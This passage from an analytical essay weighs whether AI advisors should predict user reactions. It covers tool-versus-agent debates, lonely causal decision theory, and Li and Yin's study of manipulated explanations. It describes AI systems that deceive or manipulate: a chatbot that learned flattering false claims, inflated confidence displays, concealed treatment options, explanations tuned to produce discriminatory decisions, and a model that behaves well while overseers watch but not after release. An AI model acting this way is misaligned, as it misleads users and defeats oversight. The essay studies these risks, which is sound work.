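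Karnofsky answered that programmers have often built clear interfaces for complicated software. Yudkowsky thought Google Maps was too simple to support this claim. He pointed to the winning entry in Netflix's million-dollar contest to predict film ratings, which blended 107 algorithms and whose predictions would be much harder to explain. He mainly argued that designing a safe tool takes the same expertise as designing a safe agent, though he did not deny that tools might be somewhat safer.

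Armstrong (2012) argues in *Tools versus agents* that people can judge a very complicated plan only from a summary, so the program needs a criterion for good summaries. If the criterion is that people will later agree the summary was good, a terrible plan with an attractive description can score highest. Armstrong adds that a plan achieves little if people abandon it halfway, so a program that takes this into account will favour plans that nobody wants to stop until it is too late.

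One commenter replied that predicting people's reactions also removes bad plans, because there is no point in proposing something the operators would refuse. Another objected that a tool reports which plans would score highest and does not choose its report to raise the score. This is also Karnofsky's position, and it holds only if developers never use people's reactions to decide which reports are good, which chatbot developers routinely do. Liang and colleagues trained a shopping chatbot on immediate feedback from simulated customers, and it learned to make false claims that pleased them, although nobody had given it an explicit response model.

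### The argument step by step

The case against predicting the user has three premises:

1. An advisor that scores its outputs by their predicted results has to predict the user's reaction, because the advice affects the situation through what the user does.
2. It will prefer whichever output produces the highest-scoring reaction.
3. That output need not be the most accurate one or the easiest to challenge.

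The first two premises follow from the definition of maximising the value in use. The third depends on which outputs are available and what the score includes, so it needs checking case by case.

In a hypothetical case, a tired nurse has to adjust an infusion at the end of a night shift, and the system can display either a paragraph with its reasoning or one short instruction. It makes 1,000 recommendations, of which 900 are right. With the paragraph, the nurse carries out 85% of the right ones correctly and rejects half of the wrong ones, which makes 815 good results. With the short instruction, the nurse carries out 95% of the right ones correctly and rejects 10% of the wrong ones, which makes 865. An advisor that predicts the nurse's response would choose the short instruction, which is just as accurate and helps more patients, but 90 wrong recommendations would get through instead of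 50. Even this well-meant choice makes the advice harder to challenge, unless the nurse can easily open the full reasoning.

Inflated confidence supports the argument more clearly. Vodrahalli and colleagues optimized their program only to reduce people's errors, and the resulting display showed 62% confidence as 82%, which was the wrong number for anyone who wanted to know how far to trust a particular answer.

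A concealed option is harder to detect. Suppose 90% of patients survive with treatment A and 80% with treatment B, which has much milder side effects, and half of the patients would choose B if they knew about it. Survival is then 85% if the advisor shows both treatments and 90% if it shows only A, so an advisor scored on survival alone would leave B out. A rule against false statements would not help, because everything the advisor shows is true, and patients cannot object to an omission they do not know about. But the incentive to hide B disappears if the score gives side effects the same weight as patients do, because hiding B would then lower the score. A tool that displayed only its top-ranked treatment would also omit B, though not because patients might choose it.

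In these cases the harm depends on which outputs the advisor may choose from and how well its score reflects what the user wants, both of which a developer can influence. Someone who accepts the argument can answer that the developer would have to get both right for every situation, whereas an advisor that doesn't predict the user has no incentive to exploit the developer's mistakes.

### An AI that assumes it cannot influence anyone

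*LCDT, A Myopic Decision Theory* proposes "lonely causal decision theory" (LCDT), a way for an AI to predict people without planning to influence them. Under ordinary causal decision theory, a system uses a diagram of causes and effects to choose the action with the best consequences. An LCDT system first cuts every link in the diagram through which its choice would affect the decisions of people, other agents or its later self, and then chooses as usual.

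The system still needs some prediction of what people will do. It assumes fixed probabilities $q(z')$ for its own outputs and averages the person's response over them:

$$\bar P(a \mid s) = \sum_{z'} q(z')\,P(a \mid s, z').$$

Suppose a doctor gives a drug 80% of the time when the system recommends it and 20% of the time otherwise, and the drug raises survival from 60% to 90%. Survival is then 84% if the system recommends the drug and 66% if it doesn't. If an LCDT system gives each output a probability of one half, it calculates that the doctor will give the drug 50% of the time and that survival will be 75%, whether or not it recommends the drug.

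LCDT is meant to remove the incentive to deceive, since a lie is useful only if it changes what somebody does. In one of the proposal's test problems, an AI can't tell whether it is still in training, with an overseer watching, or already in use. Misbehaving in training earns 1 point and ends the run, but misbehaving after release earns 4 points. An ordinary planner may behave well in training to reach the larger reward. An LCDT system ignores its effect on the overseer and misbehaves at once, so developers can notice and correct the problem before release.

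LCDT would severely limit an advisor. The proposal acknowledges that such a system "cannot even ask a human to open a door for it". If advice affects the patient only through the doctor's action, an LCDT system that tries to improve the patient's outcome has no reason to prefer displaying the right dose to displaying a fatal dose or a blank screen. It would also have no reason to choose clear wording for a tired nurse, warn a driver about a difficult junction or ask someone with a headache whether the pain came on suddenly.

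The proposal therefore recommends using LCDT for simulation. Developers would score the system on how closely its output matches what a chosen person, or an idealised group of people consulting each other, would say. This score does not depend on anyone's reaction, so the system would still have an incentive to match the output after the links are cut. A system that imitated a careful specialist would give good advice as a by-product, and would ask about the headache if the specialist would. But it would also manipulate people if the specialist would, and it would have no reason to reword its advice if readers kept misunderstanding it.

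The discussion below the proposal raises four objections:

- The system has to recognise people as agents. If its model represents a person as a collection of biological parts, none of which counts as an agent, there is no link to cut and deception can pay again.
- Its picture of the world can become contradictory. In one commenter's example, the system considers burning a kite that someone is about to fly. It has to predict that the kite is gone and that the person will probably go on flying it. A defender of the proposal accepts this, on the grounds that the contradiction arises only when the system decides and does not affect what it learns.
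- It can change what a decision does without changing the decision. If someone is about to press button A, the system can rewire the buttons so that A does what B did. One reply is that it would have no reason to hide the rewiring, but it would have no reason to reveal it either.
- It may accept terrible side effects on people for a tiny gain elsewhere, because it disregards effects that pass through people's decisions. The reply is that developers would see this behaviour in training and could correct it.

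As with the rewired buttons, hospital software that treated the doctor's decision as fixed could still change the dose the doctor orders by pressing the "usual order" button.

### One response model for opposite purposes

*Utilizing Human Behavior Modeling to Manipulate Explanations in AI-Assisted Decision Making* (Li and Yin, 2024) shows how easily a response model can serve either purpose. Participants in its experiment judged whether a person earned more than $50,000 a year, whether a defendant would reoffend, whether a text was biased, or whether a text was toxic. They saw an AI's answer and an explanation of how much each detail, such as the person's age or a particular word, had counted towards it. The experiment changed the explanations but kept the answers the same.

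Li and Yin recorded how 272 people responded to various explanations and trained a small neural network to predict their decisions. Its accuracy was 65% to 79%, depending on the task. They then searched for explanations that the network predicted would lead people to a chosen decision. The search started from random numbers and had no access to the AI that had made the recommendation. The explanation's overall direction had to be consistent with the recommendation, but its individual numbers did not have to reflect the AI's actual reasoning.

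In a hostile test, the explanations were used to push people toward discriminatory decisions, such as judging that men had high incomes and women did not, or that Black defendants would reoffend and white defendants would not. Compared with genuine explanations, they significantly widened the gap between groups in false positives (such as wrongly predicting that someone would reoffend) on the income and reoffending tasks. For biased texts, they instead widened the gap in missed cases. The effect for toxic texts was only marginally significant.

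In a helpful test, the chosen decision came from statistically combining people's independent answers with the AI's. This combination was generally more accurate than either alone. The explanations significantly improved accuracy on three of the four tasks. The exception was the task with toxic texts, where people who saw genuine explanations were already right more than 80% of the time.

In both tests, participants rated the manipulated explanations as no less transparent, useful or trustworthy than the genuine ones. This does not establish that people cannot detect manipulation. Each participant saw only one kind of explanation, so they had nothing to compare it with, and the researchers measured general impressions rather than asking people to pick out false explanations. The participants were also paid online workers, not experts in the subject. Still, a developer cannot rely on users'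 satisfaction to reveal manipulation.

Both sides can use these results. The helpful test shows that predicting the user can improve decisions, but even there, people saw invented accounts of the AI's reasoning, which is the danger described in the third premise. Refusing to build response models would not prevent such manipulation. In earlier work cited by Li and Yin, Lakkaraju and Bastani misled people's trust with explanations they altered by hand. A response model mainly automates this and may allow finer targeting. In *Decoding AI's Nudge*, Li, Lu and Yin (2024) model how AI assistance influences decisions and examine how the effect differs with people's cognitive styles.

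### Positions in between

A developer could let the advisor model what users understand and can do, but not what would persuade them. The map could then avoid the junction that drivers miss, and the nurse could get the short instruction. The drawback arises when a user understands advice but rejects it. An advisor barred from considering whether the user is willing to follow its advice would recommend the large dose increase that the doctor in the earlier example seldom accepts, and so lose six patients in 100 whom the moderate increase would have saved. It could also show both doses with their predicted effects and let the doctor choose.

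An advisor could choose its advice without a model of how users respond, and use such a model only to forecast what they will do. A hospital could then learn before installing a display that doctors are likely to misread it. But if developers reject one display after another until the forecast looks good, they are optimising the user's response by hand. This hardly matters when they have two designs to choose from, but with a thousand it comes close to the automatic search that limiting the model to forecasts was meant to avoid.

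One way to test whether shaping is acceptable is to ask whether it would still work if users knew about it. If it wouldn't, it works by misleading them. A nurse who learns that the system shortened its instruction will probably still find the instruction helpful, but a user who learns that "82%" means 62% will probably discount the number.

Letting users choose the advisor's aim addresses the concealed treatment most directly. Because patients may object to opaque nudges, Della Penna would base a trial's aim on the balance of welfare, autonomy and transparency that patients and decision makers would endorse. The proposal rests on a philosophical argument, not a finding about what patients want. Patients, doctors and hospitals may also want different things, and if they do, somebody still has to decide whose aim the system serves.

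| Position | Short wording for the nurse | Inflated confidence | Concealed treatment |
|---|---|---|---|
| No response model | Not chosen to suit the nurse | No incentive | Possible, but not in order to steer the patient |
| Model only understanding and ability | Allowed | Ruled out | Ruled out if understanding includes knowing the alternatives |
| Forecast the response but do not select advice by it | Forecast can warn that the long version may fail | No incentive | No incentive |
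| Disclose all shaping | Allowed and probably still works | Allowed but probably stops working | Impossible, because disclosure reveals the treatment |
| Let the user choose the aim | Allowed | Still possible if it serves the aim | No incentive if the aim covers side effects |

### Draft rules for AI advisors

Forethought's *Desired behaviour for AI advising humans on important decisions* (2026) combines several of these positions. It offers draft text for the documents in which AI companies describe how their chatbots should behave, and calls its conclusions very tentative. Under the draft text, a chatbot should advise users, not decide for them. It should ask questions when it lacks context, point out options the user has missed, and disagree openly when it has reason to. For unusually important decisions, it should ask whether the user ought to take more time or consult other people.

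Under the draft, the chatbot should also be open about considerations the user didn't ask for. In one scenario, a Senate aide wants to know which health bills could pass and would be popular in the senator's state. In the model answer, the chatbot addresses that question, then says it will "flag separately" a pandemic bill that is less popular but could matter enormously. In another scenario, a technology executive asks how to divide computing power between teams. The chatbot suggests giving more to safety research and admits that it is partly thinking of the benefit to society.

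The draft still requires a response model, because it tells the chatbot to drop a challenge to the user's framing if it expects the user to find it frustrating, and to hold back considerations that might seem preachy. The draft's rule of thumb is that the chatbot should ask whether the user would thank it, now or in hindsight. Armstrong warned about this kind of criterion, because an advisor can influence whether people are grateful. A chatbot that follows the rule could also give the least challenge to the people who resist most, as the chatbots often did in the British study of sleep apnoea.

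Forethought partly addresses this by making the chatbot more likely to speak up when more is at stake. A clearer rule would let the chatbot use its prediction to decide when and how to mention a serious risk, but not whether to mention it.

### How many outputs the advisor can choose from

The best reply from those who oppose predicting the user is that selecting messages by their predicted effect makes rare failures common. Suppose one possible message in 100 is misleading in a way that users find especially convincing. An advisor that picks a message without considering users' reactions will show such a message 1% of the time. An advisor that generates 100 messages independently and picks the most convincing will show a misleading one whenever the set contains one, which has a probability of $1 - 0.99^{100}$, or 63%. An advisor that doesn't predict reactions also makes mistakes, but it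 doesn't select the ones that users are least likely to notice.

Supporters of predicting the user can reply that ignoring people's responses also causes harm, and that this harm is easier to demonstrate. In the aviation simulations, designing the warnings around how one kind of pilot responds roughly halved near-collisions among those pilots. The warning system could do little to manipulate anyone because it could only choose among a few standard instructions.

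The argument against prediction is much stronger for chatbots, because they can write almost anything. Developers can partly address this concern by having experts approve a short list of accurate messages, each mentioning every reasonable option, and using the response model only to choose between them. A hospital could do this for a dosing display, but it would be much harder for a chatbot that has to answer whatever its users ask.
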